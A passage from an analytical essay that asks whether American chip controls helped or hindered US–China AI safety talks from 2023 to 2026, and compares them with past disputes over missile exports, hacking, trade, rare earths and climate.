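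| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | New rule on rented computing power three days earlier | Washington | Xi's general call for human control; by Bessent's account, humans in military decisions | 3, if Bessent is right |

Beijing has not gone above rung 3. It made its firmest commitment at that level in 2024, when President Biden had two months left in office.

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Gewirtz, then a Biden official, recalled in ChinaTalk that Beijing had at first given the idea a "cold shoulder". Chinese officials did not want to discuss AI safety during a heated AI competition and were unhappy about the export controls. They later agreed, and Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". He thinks Beijing realised that other countries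 expected the two leading AI powers to show leadership, and that it had little to lose by agreeing.

Both American camps can find support in this recollection. Resentment of the controls apparently made Beijing slower to engage, as Triolo would expect. But Washington tightened the controls in October 2023 and Beijing agreed to talks a month later, so the resentment was not decisive. Neither reason Gewirtz gives for the change involves chips or the size of the American lead.

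The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes both delegations in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. One of its leaders was Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, including chip controls.

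According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, both governments called the talks constructive, but some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not engage seriously with the risks of the most advanced models. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

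Two American decisions that month weaken Beall's claim that Washington lacked leverage. A week before the talks, Washington revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Any Chinese delegation would have complained about these measures. Geopolitechs also suggests that Beijing chose its delegates for a reason that has little to do with chips, which is that China saw the AI dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, and diplomats would naturally lead such an effort.

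Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, but it did not take place under Biden. In November, American officials hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

Biden and Xi reached one more agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match an American, British and French commitment that only humans would make such decisions. Beijing's own summary of the Lima meeting also included this affirmation.

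Beijing gave up very little by agreeing to the statement. No Chinese leader is known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and the statement provided for no inspections. Beijing got no relief from chip controls in return, and the Commerce Department issued its next large package of them on 2 December. Beijing did agree while tough controls were in force, as supporters of pressure can point out, but conditional coercion was not the reason, because Biden had not offered to lift the controls. His party had just lost the election, so he could hardly have promised anything about the following year.

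### Why the talks stopped in 2025

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials had no interest in AI safety. Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked it, which made a dialogue impossible whatever Beijing wanted.

American pressure rose and fell sharply that year. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again, and the two countries fought a tariff war that ended in a truce in October. None of this visibly affected AI talks. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month, Xi named AI among the promising fields for cooperation, but no dialogue on its risks followed. These changes in pressure did not test either theory, because Washington was not asking Beijing for anything on AI risk.

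### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic began briefing American officials on its AI model Mythos, which could reportedly turn software weaknesses into working attacks. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. When asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, China's Foreign Ministry said it had no information. On 19 May, after the summit, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue.

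Gewirtz ties the administration's change of attitude directly to Mythos. Geopolitechs agrees, and compares the model to the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl disaster, which frightened governments into accepting rules they had put off. Mythos convincingly explains why Washington started asking again, but it explains Beijing's answer less well. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan had heard conflicting reports of how Chinese officials regarded Mythos, and he thought the American side was pushing the topic. Beijing had also agreed to a second round of talks in 2024, long before Mythos existed, so its agreement in May 2026 needs no special explanation.

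Chinese interest in the subject had probably grown for other reasons too. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. But many Chinese participants in unofficial talks were still unimpressed by American warnings, according to Geopolitechs, whose author has attended some of the meetings. They felt China already had a fairly complete system of AI regulation while the United States lacked even a basic federal law, and they wondered why Washington should lead the conversation.

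Mythos also complicates Bessent's claim that China wanted to talk because America was ahead. Geopolitechs argues that Washington felt some urgency because America was not very far ahead. Amodei had told CNBC that Chinese systems might be only 6 to 12 months behind Mythos. If Washington required American models like Mythos to be reviewed before release, Chinese developers would catch up in the meantime. If it withheld the models altogether, criminals could wait for a Chinese one. Washington therefore needed Beijing to take similar precautions.

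Bessent could still be right about Beijing's motives, since a short American lead might worry both governments. But Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a reason to negotiate before the lead reaches the 18 or 24 months that McGuire wants, and also a reason to suspect whatever Washington proposes in the meantime.

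The May meeting is the clearest case of Beijing agreeing after American pressure had eased. It accepted a dialogue, which it had also accepted at Woodside a month after Washington tightened the controls.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

Relations over AI got worse during the summer. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that Beijing called the American accusations of distillation groundless and vowed to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. In July China also launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Beijing therefore had both a grievance and an alternative forum if it had wanted to turn Washington down.

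Beijing took part in the talks. In mid-September Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks and wanted to avoid a split between the two countries' AI systems, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US open to discussing shared AI risks with China* (2026). On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the subject one short sentence at the end of a report on trade.

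US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, though Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. Beijing therefore accepted AI talks that left out its complaints about chips, which it had not done in Geneva. McGuire wanted AI talks kept separate from chips, but Beijing's acceptance counts somewhat against his belief that it uses safety talks to get technology. He could reply that Beijing gave up less than it seems, because the same officials were negotiating over trade that week and the Chinese could raise chips there.

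The Geneva talks were the first AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments, and the New York talks were the first held through the trade channel. Roytburg calls New York the first US–China AI dialogue, though Geopolitechs says it was Geneva. The confusion comes from the Chinese Commerce Ministry, whose spokesman said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported.

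Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that He and Bessent lead the new dialogue, so the officials who negotiate tariffs now also handle AI risk. This change of channel gives the dialogue senior backers whom both presidents listen to. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks may well collapse too.

The presidents' summit in Washington ended on 25 September with agreement on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from their names for the technology. Washington promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". Such close wording suggests that officials negotiated the text, which makes it firmer than a press-conference remark.

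The channel was not ready. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something Washington would propose. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

McGuire attributes these thin results to China still believing it can catch up. Trump's wish to leave AI exactly where it was explains them at least as well. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's statement committed him to nothing specific, but Trump was the one who publicly ruled out going further.

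### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next summit to advance the SI Dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power. Xiao Qian had asked governments to avoid just this kind of timing. The rule will be easier to enforce with help from the countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The State Department was already recruiting partners, and since December 2025 it has been asking allies to support the Pax Silica declaration, a joint commitment to secure the supply chain for AI from minerals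 to chips and data centres. Beijing could easily see the declaration and the rule as parts of one plan to close every route around the controls.

The rule probably had little to do with the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the latest restrictions to divisions within the administration that had recently become public. Washington was also dealing with a spying scandal involving Nvidia, which Beijing calls a smear. Nobody appears to have designed the rule as leverage for the summit, but it could still have had that effect.

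China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times reported, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Xi was much gentler. He broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport. In their meeting on 19 November, he did not mention the rule by name, but said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not settle immediately and keep them from escalating.

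Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. The Straits Times reported that he also described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That rule would be much weaker, because it would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave the targets to machines, while the version he gave CNBC would require a person to take part every time a system chose a target.

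The Chinese accounts contain neither promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it doesn't mention military decisions either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement.

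Bessent may well be reporting accurately what Xi said. Beijing could have left it out because the Chinese military would prefer not to be constrained. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on what the machines recommend. An unwritten promise that Bessent described in two ways does not define those decisions. The Lima statement covered much less, but both governments published it and it concerned one clearly identified decision.

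Judging by Xi's published words, the new rule did not change what Beijing offered, since he had used almost the same phrase about human control in September. Supporters of pressure would expect the rule to bring a better offer, at least after some delay, and their critics would expect a worse one.

If Bessent's account is right, the military agreement was a better offer. But six days before the rule came out, he already expected to discuss human judgment, so the rule did not put the subject on the agenda. The critics can point out that he had also expected an exchange on testing, which neither the Chinese accounts nor his remarks of 20 November mention. The rule may have hindered that exchange, or the presidents may have left it to their officials.

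It is unclear whether those officials held the November round. He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the dialogue, both attended the presidents' meeting, but the published accounts of that day describe no separate session on AI. They could still have held the round after the summit, because the governments had given themselves until the end of the month.

Beijing's restraint over the rule also faced further tests. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. If Beijing revived the ban, the airport welcome would look like a way to gain time. Extending the suspension would suggest that Beijing valued its relationship with Trump more than it resented the rule, but would be little evidence of whether it would accept limits on AI.

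### Why did Beijing keep agreeing?

The trade truce may be one reason Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue. In September, the Commerce Ministry presented the AI agreement as one result of that month's trade talks. A dialogue would have let Beijing please a president whose goodwill it needed on tariffs while giving up little.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" and that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. If she is right, fear of more controls made Xi friendlier in November, and McGuire's camp could fairly cite this as evidence that pressure affects Beijing. But Xi apparently hoped to win fewer controls through personal warmth, without concessions on AI. In the algebra of coercion, he was trying to lower q, the probability of being hurt if he refused.

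The truce cannot explain Woodside or Lima, which came before it. The dates of the agreements fit better with summits. Beijing accepted something at five meetings between presidents, while the Geneva session, held six months after one summit and six months before the next, produced only a conversation. Presidents like to have something to announce, so officials look for items both sides can accept in time. But the 2025 meeting in South Korea produced no agreement on AI risk, so a summit was not enough by itself.

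Washington asked for AI talks in 2023 and 2024 and got them. It stopped asking in 2025 and got nothing, then began asking again after Mythos. The results match its requests more closely than they match its pressure. This makes it hard to use the record to explain Beijing's behaviour, because most of what changed over those three years changed in Washington.

Beijing could agree each time because Washington asked for so little. The objections that Geopolitechs attributes to Chinese experts mostly concern more demanding agreements. Some fear that joint testing would let American intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese developers, and inspection of a model's internal workings would probably cross a red line. Others doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or the next president, and worry that Washington would later use China's concessions to accuse it of breaking the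 rules. Another concern is that a two-country arrangement would weaken Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries. Washington has not yet asked for anything that would force Beijing to weigh these objections, and Trump seems unlikely to do so soon. On the day he met Xi, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

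Agreements that required little of Beijing are weak evidence for either theory, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing has a 95 percent chance of accepting each of these five requests if the pressure theory is right, and a 90 percent chance if the opposing theory is right. Five acceptances then favour the pressure theory by (0.95/0.90)⁵, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who began undecided should raise their probability for the pressure theory from 50 percent to 57 percent. Even that increase is too large, because the five cases are not independent. Three of them took place within about six months and involved the same two presidents.

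An agreement that required major concessions from Beijing would be far more informative. Suppose the chance that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres after a new round of controls was 10 percent under the pressure theory and 2 percent under the opposing theory. If Beijing then let them in, that would favour the pressure theory by 5 to 1. A refusal would be much weaker evidence, because it was likely under both theories.

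The record rules out the strongest version of each theory. Beijing agreed to talks a month after the controls of October 2023, and Xi embraced Trump two days after the rule of November 2026, so new restrictions do not make modest cooperation impossible. Beijing also agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, after months in which Washington had been easing restrictions, so it does not need new ones to cooperate.

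## What has pressure won from Beijing in other disputes?

American officials have made harder demands of Beijing in other disputes than they have so far made on AI. They wanted Chinese companies to give up missile contracts, Chinese hackers to stop stealing trade secrets, and Chinese buyers to spend an extra $200 billion on American exports. They backed many of these demands with explicit threats, and often said what China would have to do for the threats to be withdrawn. These disputes are therefore a better test of coercion than the AI talks. But in 1991 China's economy was about 6 percent the size of America's, and China had much less power to retaliate than it has today.

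### Missile and nuclear exports, 1991 to 1997

In the 1980s China's government bought fewer weapons, and its arms companies looked for customers abroad. One of them designed a missile, the M-9, purely for export. Washington wanted China to stop such sales and follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Washington also objected to Chinese help for nuclear programmes in Pakistan and Iran.

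The fullest history of these disputes is *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), by Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia. He credits American diplomacy with a significant and lasting role in China's growing restraint. His doctoral study, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), details four bargains.

| Years | What Washington wanted | Pressure | What it offered | What Beijing did | Did it last? |
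|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | No M-9s for Syria or M-11s for Pakistan, and a promise to follow the MTCR | Sanctions on two exporters, and a block on fast computers and new satellite licences | An end to the sanctions, and high-level meetings after the isolation of 1989 | Promised in writing to follow the guidelines and dropped the Syrian sale | M-11s reached Pakistan in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | A promise that clearly covered the M-11 | Sanctions on ten Chinese entities | An end to the sanctions | Promised to export no missiles of that class | For whole missiles, but not for parts and know-how |
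| 1996 | No help for Pakistani nuclear plants outside international inspection | A threat of sanctions | No sanctions | Gave a written assurance | In part, with some contacts continuing |
| 1997 | An end to nuclear cooperation with Iran | A nuclear trade agreement withheld since 1985 | That agreement, and a successful state visit | Cancelled two reactors and a uranium plant | Yes, at least until 2001 |

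The first promise failed partly because of its wording. Chinese negotiators refused to say that China "will observe" the guidelines and insisted on "intends to observe". Secretary of State James Baker announced that the promise covered the M-11, but he later acknowledged that it probably didn't. The M-11's advertised range was 290 kilometres, just under the limit.

The other cause was an American arms sale to Taiwan. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who was losing his campaign for re-election, sold the island 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. Beijing considered the sale a breach of a 1982 American promise to limit arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later, according to a former CIA official, China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation.

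The new sanctions of August 1993 did not bring a quick concession. Within weeks Washington offered to lift them in return for a firmer promise, and Beijing refused to talk. President Clinton then approved the sale of a supercomputer and loosened the rules on satellites, which brought Beijing back to talks in January 1994 but produced no further progress. The talks progressed only after June, when he dropped his threat to end China's normal trade terms over human rights. Four months later Beijing made the promise and Washington lifted the sanctions. So a modest threat worked after Clinton had withdrawn a much larger one, which Beijing believed was meant to change its political system.

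Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, remarked that history had repeated itself. But the second promise was better drafted, because it covered any missile "inherently capable" of reaching the limits, whatever range the maker advertised. China stopped exporting whole missiles of that class, but Chinese companies kept supplying parts and production equipment to Pakistan and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* counts 18 occasions between 2009 and early 2015 when the Obama administration sanctioned Chinese entities for weapons proliferation.

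The 1996 dispute began when a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets for its nuclear programme. American law required sanctions if China's leaders had knowingly allowed the sale. The State Department found no evidence that they had, and accepted a written assurance instead of imposing sanctions. The affair also embarrassed Beijing by suggesting that it could not control its own nuclear companies, and within two years China published its first full export controls on nuclear goods. But Lincy (2021), in *Valerie Lincy Testimony*, told a US commission that Beijing neither prevents nor punishes sensitive exports by private firms.

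China's promise on Iran held up best and owed the least to threats. CIA reports from 1997 to 2001 consistently found that China was keeping it. Medeiros attributes the promise to President Jiang Zemin's wish for a successful visit to Washington, the first state visit by a Chinese leader since 1985. The commercial reward was real but apparently minor, since Chinese companies had bought no American reactors by the time Medeiros finished his study. China made the promise even though members of its military and arms industry opposed it and it went beyond what the nuclear treaties required.

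Medeiros concludes that American policy more often sped up changes already under way in China than forced changes that Beijing resisted. In his account, Chinese officials gradually came to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered China too. They never saw missiles that way, regarding them as ordinary weapons, and they resented the MTCR as a club whose rules others had written. That explains why they kept their nuclear promises better than their missile promises. His evidence comes largely from interviews with officials who took part, and American negotiators had reason to exaggerate their influence, but the difference in how well China kept the two kinds of promise doesn't depend on the interviews.

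### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

For years American companies complained that Chinese hackers, some of them soldiers, were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In late August 2015, less than a month before Xi was due in Washington for a state visit, The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from such theft.

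Beijing sent its top security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. Washington did not impose the sanctions, and Xi's visit went ahead.

The demand covered only hacking to steal secrets for companies. It left both countries free to spy on each other's governments, even though American officials had just discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had taken the personnel files of millions of federal employees. Both countries made the promise, which let Xi present the agreement as a rule for both. Washington said it never stole secrets for American companies, so it gave up nothing by promising not to.

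In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit promise. FireEye gave several possible reasons, including Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which would have made it harder for officers to hack for private profit. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

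American officials later said the promise had failed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and a month later prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the allegations. By then the two countries were fighting a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by cheating. Most likely, the threat of sanctions won a real promise and reinforced a decline in hacking that had already started, with the effect lasting two or three years.

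### ZTE and the Phase One trade deal

ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, admitted in 2017 that it had broken American sanctions on Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible and banned it from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without those parts and stopped most of its business within weeks.

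Xi appealed to Trump, who ordered a settlement. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, set aside another $400 million against future violations, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors that Washington chose. American pressure did not win such complete obedience in any other case here, but the target was one company, and Washington obtained nothing comparable from the Chinese government. That July, the American chip designer Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of a Dutch rival because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

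ZTE's near-collapse showed Beijing how easily Washington could close a leading Chinese company. In September 2018 Xi said that rising protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, and that this was no bad thing. China already had plans to replace foreign technology, but what happened to ZTE gave Chinese companies their own reason to follow them.

The trade war that began that summer was a broader attempt at coercion. Trump put tariffs on most Chinese goods and demanded that China buy more from the United States and stop pressing American companies to hand over technology. In the Phase One deal of January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion of American goods and services above 2017 levels over two years. In return, Washington cancelled one planned round of tariffs and halved another, but kept a 25 percent tariff on about $250 billion of imports.

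Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, calculated that China bought about 58 percent of what it had promised to buy. Its purchases were below their level before the trade war, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's best-selling airliner explain some of the shortfall. But Washington had also kept most of its tariffs after Beijing signed, so Beijing had little tariff relief to gain by keeping its promise.

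Other parts of the deal did better. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 exchange among China specialists, points out that the deal included more than 50 pages of commitments on matters such as intellectual property and farm trade, and moved some Chinese regulations in a better direction. The same contributor thinks the experience made China a far more formidable negotiator, because China then reduced its dependence on the American market and prepared ways to retaliate.

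### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Beijing used those preparations in 2025. Trump announced new tariffs on 2 April, China responded with its own, and within ten days American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs 125 percent. On 4 April Beijing also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and other products. Shipments slowed, and carmakers outside China warned that they would have to stop production.

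In Geneva in May, the two governments each cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points, but Washington still wanted magnets from China. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes American officials looking for something to trade for the magnets, including restrictions on chip-design software that they soon withdrew. The firm interpreted Washington's reversal on sales of an Nvidia chip that July as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure was working.

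A second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule was meant to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries, and it immediately restricted thousands more companies. On 9 October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have applied even to goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

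Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and suspended most of these measures for a year. Washington put the ownership rule on hold and halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over the drug fentanyl. Beijing put its October controls on hold, promised to buy soybeans and agreed to do more against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. It kept the licensing system it had created in April.

The two governments coerced each other, but Beijing used its pressure better. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) summarises three conditions for economic leverage from the work of the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the coercer does, be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and find the concession bearable. China met all three when it withheld magnets. American factories had no other supplier ready, China lost little revenue, and Washington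 could easily grant what Beijing wanted, the suspension of a rule only a month old.

Licences also solved much of the problem of assurance. Beijing could release enough magnets to keep a factory running and hold back the next batch if Washington broke its word. A tariff announced on social media is a cruder tool, and Trump had changed his tariffs so often that Beijing could not be sure what it would get in return for a concession.

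Still, Beijing did not win outright. American tariffs at the end of 2025 were higher than when Trump took office, and both governments had made concessions mostly to get recent harm undone. A ChinaFile contributor argued even before the truce that China did not have all the leverage, although the belief that it did had changed how Washington behaved. Another noted that the American economy was still about $11 trillion larger than China's. In the negotiations over the video app TikTok that September, Bessent said that the Chinese had obtained only "the promise of things that won't happen". Coercion often wins promises of this kind, and they can be valuable.

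Beijing probably concluded that retaliation works and that concessions to Trump can wait. Another ChinaFile contributor thought fear of losing rare earths was already making Washington reluctant to expand its chip controls. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power suggests that this reluctance had limits.

China's leverage may also weaken with use, because its controls give other countries a reason to make their own rare-earth magnets, just as American chip controls give China a reason to make its own chips. When China held back rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute over islands, Japanese companies looked for other suppliers and reduced their dependence on China from roughly 90 percent to 60 percent over the following decade. The US Defense Department bought a stake in an American rare-earth miner in July 2025.

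### When Beijing cut off talks

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan despite Chinese warnings. Three days later Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. It resumed the climate talks after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but did not resume the military talks until after the two met again in Woodside, California, a year later.

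In October 2022, Washington issued chip controls that did far more material harm to China than Pelosi's visit. Xi still met Biden five weeks later and agreed to reopen some of the talks. If technological pressure made Beijing walk away from talks, we would expect it to have done so then.

The same pattern appeared in July 2024, when Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks after a single round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. A State Department official had hoped to use the talks to discuss practical ways of reducing nuclear risk, and experts might also have asked awkward questions about China's growing arsenal. Four months later, Xi still joined Biden in a brief statement on human control over nuclear weapons.

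China has made such exceptions before. NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by accident according to Washington, and Beijing froze arms control talks with the United States for about a year. But Medeiros found that Chinese officials got permission to meet the Americans in March 2000, during the freeze, to prepare for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China valued for its own reasons.

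These cases weaken the spiral model's prediction that new technology controls will by themselves end the talks. They also show that Beijing has repeatedly closed channels when relations were at their worst, which is when an incident channel has to work. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and the Chinese minister declined. Beijing could likewise stop answering an AI hotline during a quarrel over Taiwan, even if Washington had lifted every chip control, and neither side of the chip argument says much about this danger.

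### A climate agreement without threats

On 12 November 2014 Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and it would get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. China had never before set a date for its emissions to stop rising.

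Obama proposed a joint announcement in a letter to Xi that spring, and their officials negotiated quietly for months. The United States offered a substantial target of its own and made no threat comparable to those over missiles or hacking. Relations were cool, since the Justice Department had charged the five army officers in May and Beijing had suspended the cyber group, but Beijing evidently kept that dispute separate from these talks.

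China had strong reasons to agree anyway. Smog in its cities had become a political problem, its leaders wanted to sell solar panels and wind turbines, and many analysts expected emissions to peak around that time in any case. Beijing kept its target even after Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which the joint targets had helped to make possible, and it later made the target slightly stricter.

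Sceptics of pressure can cite this case as evidence that Beijing may accept a long-term limit when it sees a benefit and Washington accepts a limit too. But a country that slows its AI development while its rival races ahead may lose much more than one that burns less coal, because burning more coal than a rival brings no military advantage.

### What do the sanctions datasets show?

A few famous cases could make sanctions look more or less effective than they are, so political scientists have collected hundreds. The best-known collection is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They judged that sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34 percent of about 200 twentieth-century episodes, and in about half of those where the sender wanted only a modest change in policy.

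*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the country using sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. The 2015 hacking agreement, which the book does not score, shows how much the verdict depends on judgement. With 3 for a partial result and 3 for a substantial contribution from the threat of sanctions, the agreement would score 9 and count as a success. If Xi's army reforms were mostly responsible for the result, the contribution would fall to 2 and the total to 6, which counts as a failure.

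Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) disputed the results. Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases and accepted only five, a success rate below 5 percent. He argued that force had decided 18 of the 40, and that in others the target had conceded nothing or the quarrel was an ordinary trade dispute. Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had never claimed that sanctions worked alone. Pape's standard is too strict for the argument about AI, because nobody proposes to rely on chip controls without diplomacy. But he was right that some of the 40 successes had causes other than sanctions.

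Threats that work before anyone carries them out also complicate both counts. Suppose that 100 governments face a threat of sanctions, 40 give in at once, and 15 of the other 60 give in after the sanctions begin. The success rate is then 25 percent for imposed sanctions but 55 percent for threats and sanctions together. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, includes threats for this reason. It records negotiated settlements separately from outright surrender, and the success rate rises considerably if settlements count as successes.

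Washington won both the hacking agreement and the promise after the ring magnets with threats it did not carry out. But the chip controls are already in force, and governments that give in easily have usually done so before a threat is carried out.

Daniel Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that a government's response to a threat depends on whether it expects more conflict with the country making it. A concession to a likely future enemy makes that enemy stronger and invites further demands, while a concession to an ally does little lasting harm. Governments are therefore quicker to threaten rivals than allies, but they get less from rivals. In one of his examples, Washington persuaded South Korea in the 1970s to give up a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs, with much less trouble than it later had with North Korea.

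One more term in the earlier condition for coercion captures his point. Let w be what a concession would cost Beijing in later quarrels with Washington. Beijing now complies when

(q − q′)h ≥ c + w.

In the earlier example, Beijing expected Washington to lift the controls, so complying spared it a loss of 7 and caused a loss of 4. Complying is still worthwhile if w is 1 or 2. If Beijing expects decades of rivalry and w is 4, its total loss from complying is 8, so it refuses even though the pressure and the demand are the same.

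The Chinese cases broadly fit. In 1997 Jiang hoped for what both governments called a constructive strategic partnership, and he made a promise that required China to give something up, which China kept. By 2020 few people in Beijing expected such a partnership, and China did not buy what it had promised. In 2025 it retaliated within days. But China had also grown much stronger over those years, and a stronger country can refuse demands more easily, whatever it expects of the future. These cases aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, but both imply that the same pressure will achieve less now than in the 1990s.

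### How similar is AI?

The demands that worked were usually narrow, fairly easy for Beijing to accept and visible enough for Washington to check. The demand for no new nuclear cooperation with Iran was not especially easy to accept, but it was narrow and Washington could check compliance. American intelligence agencies could look for reactors and engineers, and a conversion plant is hard to hide.

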